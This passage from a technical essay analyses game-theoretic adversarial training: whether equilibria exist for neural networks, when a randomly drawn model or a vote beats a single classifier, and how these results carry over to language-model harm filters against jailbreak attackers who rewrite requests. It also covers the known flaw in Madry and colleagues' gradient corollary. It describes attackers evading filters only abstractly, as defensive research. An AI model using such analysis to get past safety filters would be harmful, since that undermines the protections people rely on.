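The functions $F$ and $G$ map each player's parameters to a strategy, and $L$ is convex in the defender's strategy and concave in the attacker's. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) credits earlier work with introducing this class of games, though work on hidden convexity in ordinary minimisation goes back at least to 1996.

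Flokas and colleagues look for parameters that produce an equilibrium of the hidden game $L$. At such a solution, neither player would gain even if it could change its outputs directly. They assume that the hidden game has an equilibrium, noting that it may have none if the strategies are unbounded. They also assume that $F$ and $G$ are smooth and that each parameter affects only one output number.

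A language model shares its weights across all prompts, so it completely violates the assumption of separate parameters. Even the probabilities of different responses to one prompt depend on each other, because they must add up to 1. Flokas and colleagues give an example where a generator's probabilities must also add up to 1, and they enforce this with an extra variable, a Lagrange multiplier. Giving every output its own parameters comes close to assuming a tabular policy, for which a saddle point already exists.

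*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) allows shared weights and proves that a form of gradient training reaches a saddle point with high probability. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, smooth activation functions and suitably scaled random starting weights. The loss must be strongly convex in the defender's outputs and strongly concave in the attacker's, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The hidden layer must also be very wide, with a width that grows roughly as $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples and inputs of dimension $d$.

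In a wide enough network, small changes to the weights can move the outputs on all $n$ training examples in any combination of directions. Near its starting point, the network therefore behaves like a table with $n$ nearly independent rows. For $n = 10{,}000$ examples and $d = 1{,}000$ input dimensions, a width of $n^3/d$ is a billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors.

Jailbreaking doesn't fit this theorem well. The theorem assumes a game in which each network processes its own fixed dataset and the loss combines their outputs. In jailbreaking, the attacker's output is the defender's input, so to fit the theorem, the defender's dataset would have to include every prompt the attacker might write. With the earlier illustrative limit of 1,000 tokens, $n$ would be about $10^{5000}$, far too many for any real network.

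The curvature condition also fails. Expected harm is linear in a language model's output probabilities but not convex in its logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into those probabilities. In the one-weight refusal example, the loss $1/(1+e^\theta)$ curves upward for positive $\theta$ and downward for negative $\theta$.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also assume that a saddle point exists. They call this assumption mild, partly because their training keeps the parameters in a bounded region, where they say classical minimax theorems guarantee a saddle point. But boundedness alone isn't enough, since both interval games have bounded strategies and neither has a saddle point in pure strategies. A better argument would be that a sufficiently wide network can produce any outputs on its training examples. The available outputs would then form a convex set, and an equilibrium of the hidden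 game would give a saddle point in the weights.

### A minimax theorem for networks of limited capacity

Gidel and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium exists between single networks, provided that each network only has to perform well against smaller networks. The proof relies on the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs. Averaging the weights of the two harm detectors gives zero, but averaging their outputs gives $|x|$. A single larger network can compute the average output by running both detectors side by side and halving the output of each. In general, one network with $Kp$ parameters can compute the average output of $K$ networks with $p$ parameters each.

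The proof first lets each player use any average or random mixture of small networks. These form convex sets, so Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium. That equilibrium might require a very large number of networks, so the proof then replaces each player's mixture with a random sample of $K$ networks from it. Against any one opponent, a large enough sample almost certainly gives nearly the same loss as the full mixture. There are infinitely many opponents, but their weights are bounded and the loss changes gradually with the weights, so checking a finite set that comes close to all of them is enough. Some sample therefore nearly matches the full mixture's loss against every opponent. The final step combines the sampled networks into one.

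If the small networks have $p_\varepsilon$ parameters and the permitted error is $\varepsilon$, the sample size $K$ grows roughly as $p_\varepsilon/\varepsilon^2$. The combined network then needs about $p=Kp_\varepsilon\approx p_\varepsilon^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters. This explains the form of the theorem's bound,

$$p_\varepsilon\ \ge\ C\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{\log(R\sqrt p/\varepsilon)}},$$

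where $R$ limits the size of the weights and $C$ is a constant that depends on the game. Neither large network can then lose by more than $\varepsilon$, plus a small term that shrinks as $R$ grows, to any opponent with $p_\varepsilon$ parameters. If we set $C$ to 1 and ignore the logarithm, protection against opponents with a million parameters at $\varepsilon=0.1$ would take a network with $10^{14}$ parameters.

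The theorem assumes that the loss is linear in each player's function or distribution, that the weights are bounded, and that small changes in either description cause only proportionate changes in the loss. At least one player must choose a probability distribution, which a ReLU network produces from a single random number between 0 and 1. The network can represent a mixture of smaller networks by imitating a different one on each part of that interval, so it can randomise between strategies with a single set of weights.

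Gidel and colleagues tested whether the result might hold more widely by training pairs of networks to play a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their armies among several battlefields. Each network received 16 random numbers instead of the one that the theorem allows. During training, the advantage of an opponent who played a best response shrank. This supports the idea that single networks can learn to randomise well, at least in a small game with three battlefields.

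Applying the theorem to a language model would take more work, because placing two models side by side and averaging their final outputs averages their logits, which generally isn't the same as averaging their response probabilities. A larger network might approximate the averaged probabilities, but the construction for combining functions doesn't show how large it would have to be.

Gidel and colleagues themselves distinguish adversarial training from the games for which a minimax theorem matters most. In poker, players choose a strategy without knowing their opponent's, whereas an adversarial attack comes after the developers have fixed the classifier. The limit on the attacker's capacity is also hard to justify for a deployed language model. The attacker may be a person or a larger model, and a small program can store a successful prompt that took far more computing power to find.

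## When choosing a model at random restores an equilibrium, and when it helps

A company can train several networks, publish the probability of using each one, and draw one at random for each prompt, instead of fitting a mixture of models into a single network. A game with such a mixed defence has an equilibrium, or comes arbitrarily close to one, however irregularly the loss depends on the networks' weights. This doesn't guarantee that the mixture is safer than the best single network. Papers on image classifiers seem to contradict each other about whether it is, mostly because they make different assumptions.

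### Why the loss becomes linear

Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over settings $\theta$ of the weights. Against an attack $a$, the expected loss is

$$L(\mu,a)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta,a).$$

If the company uses distribution $\mu_1$ with probability $t$ and $\mu_2$ otherwise, its expected loss is $tL(\mu_1,a)+(1-t)L(\mu_2,a)$. The loss is therefore linear in $\mu$, even if $L(\theta,a)$ has many local maxima and minima as a function of $\theta$. Mixing changes only how often each network runs. Averaging the weights of the two harm detectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ produced a detector that flags nothing, but using one of the two, chosen by coin toss, classifies every prompt correctly.

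A mixture of two distributions over models is also a distribution over models, so the defender's set is convex too. Mixing therefore fixes both problems with neural networks, that the loss is not convex in the weights and that the set of response probabilities is not convex.

In the model whose single weight $w$ controls refusals of both a harmful and a harmless prompt, randomising only the attack left a gap between 0.5 and 0.453. Suppose the company refuses everything with probability 0.36 and otherwise runs the model with $w=-0.88$. It then answers the harmful prompt about 45.3% of the time and refuses the harmless prompt equally often. The worst-case loss falls to 0.453, which closes the gap.

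### An equilibrium without convexity

Meunier and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for classifiers. The attacker may move each input by at most a distance $\varepsilon$, and may choose the new position at random. The theorem assumes that

- the inputs belong to a space in which every closed ball is compact, such as ordinary finite-dimensional space;
- the loss is measurable and lies between 0 and some bound $M$;
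- for each classifier, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.

Let $Q$ range over the distributions of labelled inputs that the attacker can produce. Then

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\ =\ \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,x,y).$$

The duality gap is zero. The defender may still have no optimal mixture, but for every $\delta>0$ some mixture has a worst-case loss within $\delta$ of the game's value, so an approximate equilibrium exists. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights, or if the defender mixes a finite list of models.

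Only the approximate version applies to the one-weight model, because its best mixture includes a model that refuses everything, which no finite $w$ can produce. Mixtures can therefore approach the value of 0.453 but not reach it. Capping $w$ would make the optimum attainable, and a high enough cap would hardly change the value.

For language models, we can get the same result from Sion's theorem, because the expected loss is now linear in both players' distributions. The theorem requires only one of the two sets of distributions to be compact, and the attacker's set is compact when there are finitely many prompts.

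The theorem also gives a way to measure how much the defender could gain by randomising. A player who moves second never needs to randomise, so the attacker-first value is the same whether or not the defender may mix. The gap that remains when only the attacker randomises therefore equals the largest reduction in worst-case loss that a mixed defence could achieve. In the one-weight model this gap is $0.5-0.453=0.047$. In the interval game with loss $(t-a)^2$ it is zero, since the attacker's coin toss closes the gap by itself.

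Finding the best mixture of a given list of $K$ models is a convex problem in $K$ probabilities. Meunier and colleagues propose an algorithm that repeatedly finds a nearly worst-case attack on the current mixture and shifts probability away from the models it hurts. After $T$ steps, the best mixture so far is within $2\delta+2M\sqrt{K/T}$ of the optimum, where $\delta$ bounds the error in the attack's estimated losses. With four models and losses of at most 1, the second term falls to 0.1 after 1,600 steps. But finding the nearly worst-case attack needed at each step is usually NP-hard.

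Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, update both the networks and the probability of choosing each one. They prove that an idealised version of their method, which runs in continuous time and can spread probability over infinitely many networks, converges to a mixed equilibrium. The practical version uses a fixed number of networks and takes discrete steps.

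### Three points on a line

Meunier and colleagues motivate randomising with a small classification problem. Half of the examples sit at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with the label +1. The attacker can move each example by at most 1. Classifier $f_1$ predicts +1 to the left of −½, and classifier $f_2$ predicts +1 to the right of ½.

Against $f_1$, the attacker moves the examples at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. The classifier misclassifies the examples at 1 even without an attack, so its worst-case loss is 1. By symmetry, $f_2$ also has a worst-case loss of 1.

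Now suppose the defender tosses a coin between them. Moving an example from 0 to the left fools only $f_1$, and moving it to the right fools only $f_2$, so these examples contribute a loss of ½ each. The examples at −1 and 1 can still move to 0, where both classifiers predict −1, so they contribute 1 each. The worst-case loss of the mixture is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1\ =\ \tfrac34.$$

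Choosing at random between the two useless classifiers gives a somewhat useful one, but a classifier that always predicts +1 does at least as well. It is wrong only on the examples that start at 0, so its worst-case loss is ½. No classifier, random or not, can do better, because the attacker can move every example to 0, where the two labels are equally common. The constant classifier and this attack form a saddle point with no randomness on either side.

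The improvement from 1 to ¾ is thus only relative to $f_1$ and $f_2$. The defender could have done better by shifting the threshold of $f_2$ from ½ to −3, so that it predicts +1 everywhere the attacker can reach.

### When a mixture beats its parts

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly how much a mixture gains over its members. They use the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a labelled example $z$, let $V(z)$ be the set of models that the attacker can fool with some permitted change, which may be a different change for each model. Let $m(z)$ be the largest total probability of models that one and the same change can fool. The matching penny gap is

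$$\pi(z)\ =\ \mu(V(z))-m(z).$$

The name comes from a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side. The attacker is in a similar position if each change fools only one of the models, because to succeed it must then guess which model the defender has drawn.

Write $W$ for the worst-case loss. For a single model, $W(\theta)$ is the share of examples on which the attacker can fool it. Averaging this over the models gives the expected value of $\mu(V(z))$. Against the mixture, the attacker has to settle on one change before the draw, and the best one succeeds with probability $m(z)$, so $W(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_z\,m(z)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

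$$W(\mu)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,W(\theta)\ -\ \mathbb{E}_z\,\pi(z).$$

A mixture's loss is therefore never higher than the average loss of its models. To beat the best single model in the class, the mixture's expected matching penny gap must be larger than the difference between that average and the best model's loss. Adding a weak model to the mixture raises the average loss, and only a larger gap can offset the increase.

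Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate this with four points in the plane. The point $(0,1)$ has label +1 and carries half of the probability. The points $(-2.7,1.1)$, $(2.7,1.1)$ and $(0,-2)$ have label −1 and carry a sixth each. The attacker can move a point by at most 1. No straight line can separate the labels robustly, and the best linear classifiers have a worst-case loss of 1/3. Two of them are

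$$f_1:\ 0.825\,x_1+0.565\,x_2+0.537>0,\qquad f_2:\ -0.825\,x_1+0.565\,x_2+0.537>0,$$

where each predicts +1 if its inequality holds. Both are safe at $(0,1)$. Classifier $f_1$ is wrong at the right-hand point and $f_2$ at the left-hand point. The attacker can fool either of them at $(0,-2)$, but by moving the point in different directions. To fool both at once, the attacker would have to move it upwards by about 1.05, which is slightly too far.

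In an even mixture, the matching penny gap at $(0,-2)$ is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. It is zero at the other points, where the attacker can fool at most one classifier. The expected gap is therefore $\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{12}$, and the mixture's worst-case loss is $\tfrac13-\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac14$, which is lower than that of any linear classifier.

For two models, the identity leads to a simple rule that Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, had found separately. Let $r$ be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same change. If the defender uses the models with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, each of these examples has a gap of $\min(p,1-p)$, so

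$$W\ =\ p\,W_1+(1-p)\,W_2-r\min(p,\,1-p).$$

This function consists of two straight pieces that meet at $p=\tfrac12$, so it reaches its minimum at 0, ½ or 1, and an uneven mixture is never the only best choice. If $r$ exceeds $|W_1-W_2|$, the even mixture is the unique optimum, with a loss of $\tfrac12(W_1+W_2-r)$. Otherwise, using the better model every time is optimal.

The even split depends on a definite yes or no for every combination of example, change and model. In the example with filters A and B, each attack had only a chance of success against each filter, so the optimum could be one third, which this rule would exclude.

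Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a lower bound on the loss of a larger mixture. If we order $M$ models by worst-case loss, from $W_1$ up to $W_M$, no mixture of them can have a worst-case loss below the smallest of $W_1, W_2/2,\dots,W_M/M$. Four models with a loss of 0.5 each could reach 0.125 only if the attacker could never fool two of them with the same change.

### With two labels, a vote does at least as well

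In the four-point example, the defender can do better than the mixture by predicting $+1$ only if both $f_1$ and $f_2$ do. This rule is right at $(0,1)$, where both classifiers are safe. At each side point, one classifier is safe and predicts $-1$, so the rule correctly predicts $-1$ too. At $(0,-2)$, the attacker can never fool both classifiers at once, so the rule is right there as well. Its worst-case loss is 0, compared with 1/4 for the mixture.

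More generally, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every random classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier has a worst-case loss at least as low. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier predicts label 1 for input $x$. For a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $h^\alpha$ be the deterministic classifier that predicts 1 when $h(x)>\alpha$. If we draw $\alpha$ uniformly at random, $h^\alpha$ predicts 1 with probability $h(x)$, so the original classifier is a mixture of these threshold classifiers.

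That mixture has no matching penny gap. On an example with label 0, the attacker picks the permitted input with the highest $h$, which fools every threshold classifier that any permitted input could fool. With label 1, the same is true of the input with the lowest $h$. So, by the identity, the worst-case loss of the random classifier equals the average loss of the threshold classifiers, and at least one of them is at least as good as the average. If no input attains the highest or lowest value, the average can only be lower, so the conclusion still holds.

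An even mixture of two classifiers has two threshold rules. The first predicts +1 if either classifier does, and the second only if both do. In the four-point example, their losses are 1/2 and 0, which average to the mixture's loss of 1/4. In the example on the line, their losses are 1 and 1/2, which average to 3/4. The second rule never predicts +1 in that example, so it is another constant classifier.

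A weighted vote among many classifiers can similarly replace a mixture of them. The vote may lie outside the original class, as it does in the four-point example, where it predicts +1 inside a wedge. No linear classifier can represent that region, but a small ReLU network could. The vote also takes more compute to run than the mixture, because it needs the output of every member, while a mixture runs only one. If the class already contains every such combination, randomising within it gains nothing. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that this holds whenever the class is closed under unions and intersections of the regions labelled 1.

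Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, consider a defender who may choose any measurable decision region. They prove that, with two labels and a 0–1 loss, the game has an equilibrium in which the defender uses a single deterministic classifier. This is consistent with the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, which applies to whatever class of models the defender has. If the class is large enough, one of the optimal mixtures puts all its weight on one model.

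### Attackers who pay for their changes

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They also study two labels and a very large class of classifiers, but find no equilibrium in deterministic strategies and prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better. The difference is that their attacker incurs a penalty for changing examples. In one version, the penalty for moving an example is $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, and in another it depends on the distance moved.

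Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for changing examples in order to remove an equilibrium they regard as trivial. Without the penalty, the attacker can move every example towards the boundary between the labels, even those it cannot push across. In their illustration with two bell curves, the best boundary then stays where it was. With the penalty, the attacker moves only the examples that can cross, and the defender's best response is to reverse the labels near the boundary. The attacker then prefers a different attack, and the two never reach an equilibrium.

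To beat a classifier $h_1$, Pinot and colleagues mix it with $h_2$, the best response to the optimal attack on $h_1$. They give $h_1$ a probability $\alpha$ above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the attacker's penalty for moving an example. Suppose $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$. Against $h_1$ alone, the attacker gains $1-0.2=0.8$ by pushing an example across the boundary. Against the mixture, the same move fools only $h_1$ and gains $0.9-0.2=0.7$. The mixture also makes some examples farther from the boundary vulnerable, because the attacker can move them to where $h_2$ is wrong. But the attacker doesn't move them, because fooling $h_2$ alone is worth only 0.1, less than the penalty of 0.2.

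The mixture's advantage on each such example is $1-\alpha$, which the condition on $\alpha$ keeps below $\lambda$. The advantage therefore goes to zero as the penalty $\lambda$ does, and at $\lambda=0$ no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. This is consistent with the results for unpenalized changes.

The voting argument requires one change to be the worst for every threshold. It can fail if some changes cost the attacker more than others, or if some successes are worth more, because the attacker's best change can then depend on the threshold. Similarly, in the hidden-intent example, refusing one wording half the time helped only because the two wordings were worth different amounts to the attacker.

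The lack of an equilibrium implies that no deterministic classifier is the best response to every attack at once. It does not imply, as Pinot and colleagues conclude, that no deterministic classifier can be proof against every attack. Being the best response to every attack is a much stronger requirement than having the lowest worst-case loss. Their theorem about mixtures is better evidence for randomising because it compares worst-case losses directly.

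### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, randomising can help even if the attacker incurs no penalty for changing inputs and the defender may use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an example that García Trillos and others found earlier. Three equally likely points have three different labels, and the attacker can move any two of the points to the same position, but not all three.

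A deterministic classifier has to give one label at each of these common positions, so it can protect at most one of any two points, and therefore at most one point in total. Its worst-case loss is at least 2/3. A random classifier can give each of the two relevant labels with probability ½ at every common position, and the correct label elsewhere, which gives a worst-case loss of 1/2. No random classifier can do better, because the attacker can send half of each point's probability mass to each of its two common positions, where any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

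Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, turn such examples into a general calculation. Let example $i$ have probability $\omega_i$, and let $q_i$ be the probability with which the classifier gets it right under the worst attack. If the attacker can move a group $e$ of examples with different labels to a common input, the probabilities of their labels there add up to at most 1. The best classifier solves

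$$\max_q\ \sum_i \omega_i q_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

Each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, but can take any value from 0 to 1 for a randomised one. The two maxima are the largest shares of examples that each kind of classifier can protect, and their difference is the gain from randomising.

Suppose five equally likely points form a ring, each with its own label and each confusable only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect two of the five, for a loss of 3/5, and a random one can protect each point half the time, for a loss of 1/2. This gain is smaller than the triangle's. The gain is larger with $K$ points when any two can be confused with each other but no three can be confused at once. The deterministic loss is then $1-1/K$ and the random loss is still 1/2, so with ten points randomising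 cuts the loss from 0.9 to 0.5.

The gain approaches ½ as $K$ grows and can never exceed ½ in this setting. Among the examples that the best random classifier protects with probability above ½, no two with different labels can share an input, since their probabilities would add up to more than 1. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect all of these examples fully, and randomising can gain at most ½ on each of the others.

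Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also identify two patterns and find that choosing a model at random brings no gain unless at least one of them occurs. The first is a group of examples, like the triangle, in which any two can meet but all of them can't meet in one place. The second is a ring of five or more examples, odd in number, or the same ring with confusable and safe pairs swapped. Neither pattern can occur with two labels, because a group in which every example has a different label then has at most two members, and the labels around a ring have to alternate, so its length is even.

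These patterns are necessary for randomization to help, but they are not sufficient, because the probabilities matter too. If the three points of the triangle had probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always protecting the first would be better than protecting each of the three half the time. Deciding whether the gain from randomization exceeds a given amount is computationally hard in general.

| Setting | Labels | Attacker's changes | Defender's choices | Can randomising beat every single model? |
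|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | Free | A given class of models | Sometimes |
| Pinot and colleagues | Two | Costly | Very large class | Yes |
| Pydi and Jog | Two | Free | Any measurable region | No |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | Two | Free | A class that includes the votes | No |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2025 | Three or more | Free | Any classifier | Sometimes, by up to 1/2 |

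### What mixtures of image classifiers gained

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. But a year later, Meunier and colleagues reported a gain of just over one percentage point. With two networks, their training took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and with four networks it took about twelve times as long.

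Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that under a stronger evaluation the large gain disappeared and the 2020 mixture was less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

The rule for two models explains why that mixture was a poor candidate. Pinot and colleagues trained the second network in the ordinary way on images designed to fool the first, and according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the attacker could fool this second network on every image. Its worst-case loss was therefore 1, while the first network's was about 0.58, given its reported accuracy of 42%. Because the two losses differed by 0.42, mixing would have helped only if the attacker could fool each network separately, but not both at once, on more than 42% of images, or nearly three quarters of those on which the first network was vulnerable. The mixture also gave the second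 network a weight of only 0.2, and an uneven mixture of two models is never uniquely optimal.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) trained each new network against attacks on the whole mixture, so that it stayed reasonably robust by itself. The table gives their results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 under the stronger evaluation.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Computation per image |
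|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 48.7% | 81.0% | 1 |
| Random choice among four trained independently | 51.4% | 81.0% | 1 |
| Random choice among four trained together | 52.1% | 83.5% | 1 |
| Combined output of four networks | 52.2% | 85.1% | 4 |

The gain over a single network is 3.4 percentage points, and training four networks from different random starting points is enough to get most of it. The mixture is almost as robust as an ensemble that runs all four networks and uses a quarter of the computation per image, though it still has to store all four. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that one larger network can match such an ensemble in both robustness and computation, so four small networks aren't obviously the best use of the training budget.

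These gains are far below the theoretical limit because a change that fools one network usually fools the others too. With two networks, accuracy under attack rose from 48.7% to 50.5%. If the second network was about as robust as the first, the formula for two models implies that $r$ was about 3.6%. On nearly all the images where both networks were vulnerable, a single change could fool both.

### From classifiers to language models

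These theorems and experiments concern classifiers, so we can only infer how they apply to language models. The closest match is a filter that either blocks a prompt or lets it through, since it has two possible outputs and each request has a correct one. A harmful request has a set of permitted rewrites instead of a ball of nearby images, but the voting argument doesn't use distance, so it also works for rewrites. If all errors of the same kind count equally, a company that draws one of several filters at random could do at least as well with some fixed vote among them.

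In the example with filters A and B, the company could run both and block any prompt that either one blocks. Attack 1 would then succeed at most 20% of the time and attack 2 at most 10%, compared with 43.3% for the best mixture. The example leaves out harmless prompts, which this rule would block more often. Harmless prompts count towards the loss in the full theorem, and the best vote may need a different threshold.

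Choosing the blocking threshold of a single harm score at random wouldn't help either. The rewrite with the lowest score gets past every threshold that any rewrite could get past, so, unlike in matching pennies, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the threshold in advance. Randomising becomes worthwhile if some rewrites take attackers more effort or if they value some answers more than others. Both seem realistic, since a heavily disguised request takes effort and often gets a vaguer answer. A company might also prefer to pick one filter at random because it can't afford to run them all.

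Free text may reduce to the case of two labels, although it looks more like the case of many because different requests call for different responses. Suppose that only harmful users disguise their requests, and that refusing is the right response to every harmful user. Then the defender's only sensible options for each prompt are to refuse or to give the answer that best suits the harmless senders. The attacker can make the defender unsure whether to answer, but not which answer to give, so a triangle can't arise.

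A triangle could arise if attackers tampered with requests that have several different correct responses. This might happen with an assistant that reads incoming emails and chooses among several tools. If an attacker could make any two kinds of email look alike, but not three, a random choice of tool would have a lower worst-case error rate than any fixed rule. The classifier papers don't address whether real attacks produce such patterns.

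Language models differ from most classifiers in another way, because they already sample their responses. Suppose a company draws model $k$ with probability $\mu_k$ for each prompt. The user then faces the response probabilities

$$\pi_\mu(y\mid x)\ =\ \sum_k \mu_k\,\pi_k(y\mid x).$$

This is an ordinary policy, and the expected loss depends only on these probabilities. If a single network in the class produces them, drawing among models gives no extra protection against an attacker who makes one attempt. A tabular policy can always produce them. Mixing therefore helps against such an attacker only if no single network in the class can match these probabilities or do better with different ones.

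The one-weight model can't match the best mixture of such models, because no single $w$ gives the right refusal probability on both prompts. With a second weight, the model could treat the two prompts separately, and its worst-case loss would fall close to zero. As with the wedge in the four-point example, a single model from a slightly richer class does better than a mixture of models from the original class.

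A large language model has an advantage as an imitator because it writes one token at a time. After the first few tokens $y_{<t}$, the mixture's next-token probabilities are

$$\pi_\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ =\ \sum_k P(k\mid x,y_{<t})\,\pi_k(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $P(k\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability that model $k$ wrote those tokens. Suppose two models are equally likely, and one opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Once the response has opened with a refusal, the weights are 99% and 1%, so the imitator only has to continue in the manner of the first model. Redrawing the model at every token would be different, and could produce a response that starts as a refusal and ends as a harmful answer.

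A company could try to build such an imitator by training one network on responses sampled from the mixture. With enough data and capacity, the training loss is lowest when the network reproduces $\pi_\mu$ on the training prompts. An attacker will look for other prompts, where the copy may behave differently from all the original models. The company would avoid that risk by keeping the original models and choosing one at random, but it would have to store them all. Even then, the gain depends on how often a prompt that works on one model fails on the others.

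## What gradient training finds without a saddle point

A company trains each network with gradient steps, whether it deploys one or draws at random among several. When the weights are bounded, a robust optimum exists even if the game has no saddle point, but the existence proof does not show how to find it. The usual method is to search for the attack that does the most damage to the current model, change the weights slightly to reduce the loss on that attack, and repeat.

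### A gradient step on the worst attack

Let $\varphi(\theta)=\max_a L(\theta,a)$ be the worst-case loss of a network with weights $\theta$. Its gradient looks hard to compute, because the worst attack changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, deals with this. Suppose that the set of attacks is compact, that the loss is differentiable in the weights, and that the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,a)$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $a$ together. Let $A^*(\theta)$ be the set of worst attacks on the network. If the weights move a short way in the direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

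$$\varphi'(\theta;h)\ =\ \max_{a\in A^*(\theta)}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,a).$$

If there is only one worst attack $a^*$, then $\varphi$ is differentiable and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,a^*)$. Developers can then treat the attack as an ordinary training example and ignore how the attacker will respond to the new weights. The theorem also covers a finite set of prompts, because finite sets are compact.

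In a corollary, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that, for any worst attack $\bar a$ with a nonzero gradient, a small enough step in the direction $-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\bar a)$ lowers the worst-case loss, even if other attacks are equally bad. They used this to justify training on a single attack per image, which they found by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the image to increase the loss and moves it back into the permitted set whenever it leaves.

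### Why the corollary fails

The corollary is false, as Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. One of them, Cevher, gives a counterexample in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the defender have a single weight $t$, let the attacker choose $a$ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be $ta$. The worst-case loss is $|t|$. At $t=0$ every attack causes a loss of 0, so every attack is a worst attack. If the search returns $a=1$, the gradient is 1, and the corollary implies that reducing $t$ slightly will lower the worst-case loss. But for any step size $\eta>0$, the attacker switches to $a=-1$ at $t=-\eta$, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to $\eta$.

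The proof checks the wrong direction. Mądry and colleagues put $h=+\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\bar a)$ into Danskin's formula and find that the worst-case loss $\varphi$ rises at a rate of at least $\|h\|^2$. If $\varphi$ were smooth, it would then fall in the direction $-h$, but it can have a kink, as $|t|$ does at 0. The loss also rises in the direction $-h$ whenever some other worst attack has a gradient more than 90 degrees away from $h$.

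In the counterexample, $t=0$ was already the best setting, but the same thing can happen far from an optimum. Suppose that a network has two weights and that two attacks are tied for worst, with gradients $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. A small step of $-\eta g_1$ lowers the loss from the first attack by $10\eta$ and raises the loss from the second by $2\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises. A small step in the direction $(0,-1)$ would have lowered both losses.

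Training pushes the highest losses toward a tie because it keeps lowering whichever one is highest. If the second attack's loss is lower by $\Delta$, the step still raises the worst-case loss when $2\eta$ exceeds $\Delta$. A small enough $\eta$ prevents this in a near tie, but in an exact tie the step raises the worst-case loss however small $\eta$ is.

Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many local maxima that were far apart but had almost the same loss. They took this as evidence that the attack could be trusted. Cevher presents similar measurements as evidence that the worst attack is usually not unique. Both conclusions can be right, because the search may reliably get close to the highest loss but return an arbitrary one of several nearly tied attacks.

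The method can work even though the corollary is false. If the loss is convex in the weights, then, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, the gradient $g$ at any worst attack is a subgradient of $\varphi$. This means that for every other setting $\theta'$,

$$\varphi(\theta')\ \ge\ \varphi(\theta)+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

If $\theta'$ is better than $\theta$, then $g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$ is negative, so a short step against $g$ brings the weights closer to $\theta'$, even if the step raises the worst-case loss. With the loss $ta$ and steps of 0.1, a defender that starts at $t=0.25$ goes to 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and back to 0.05. It keeps oscillating within 0.1 of the optimum, but would converge to it if the steps shrank. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so this argument doesn't directly apply to it.

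### Combining the gradients of several attacks

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi, uses several worst attacks at once. If their gradients are $g_1,\dots,g_M$, the method finds the shortest weighted average

$$v\ =\ \sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,$$

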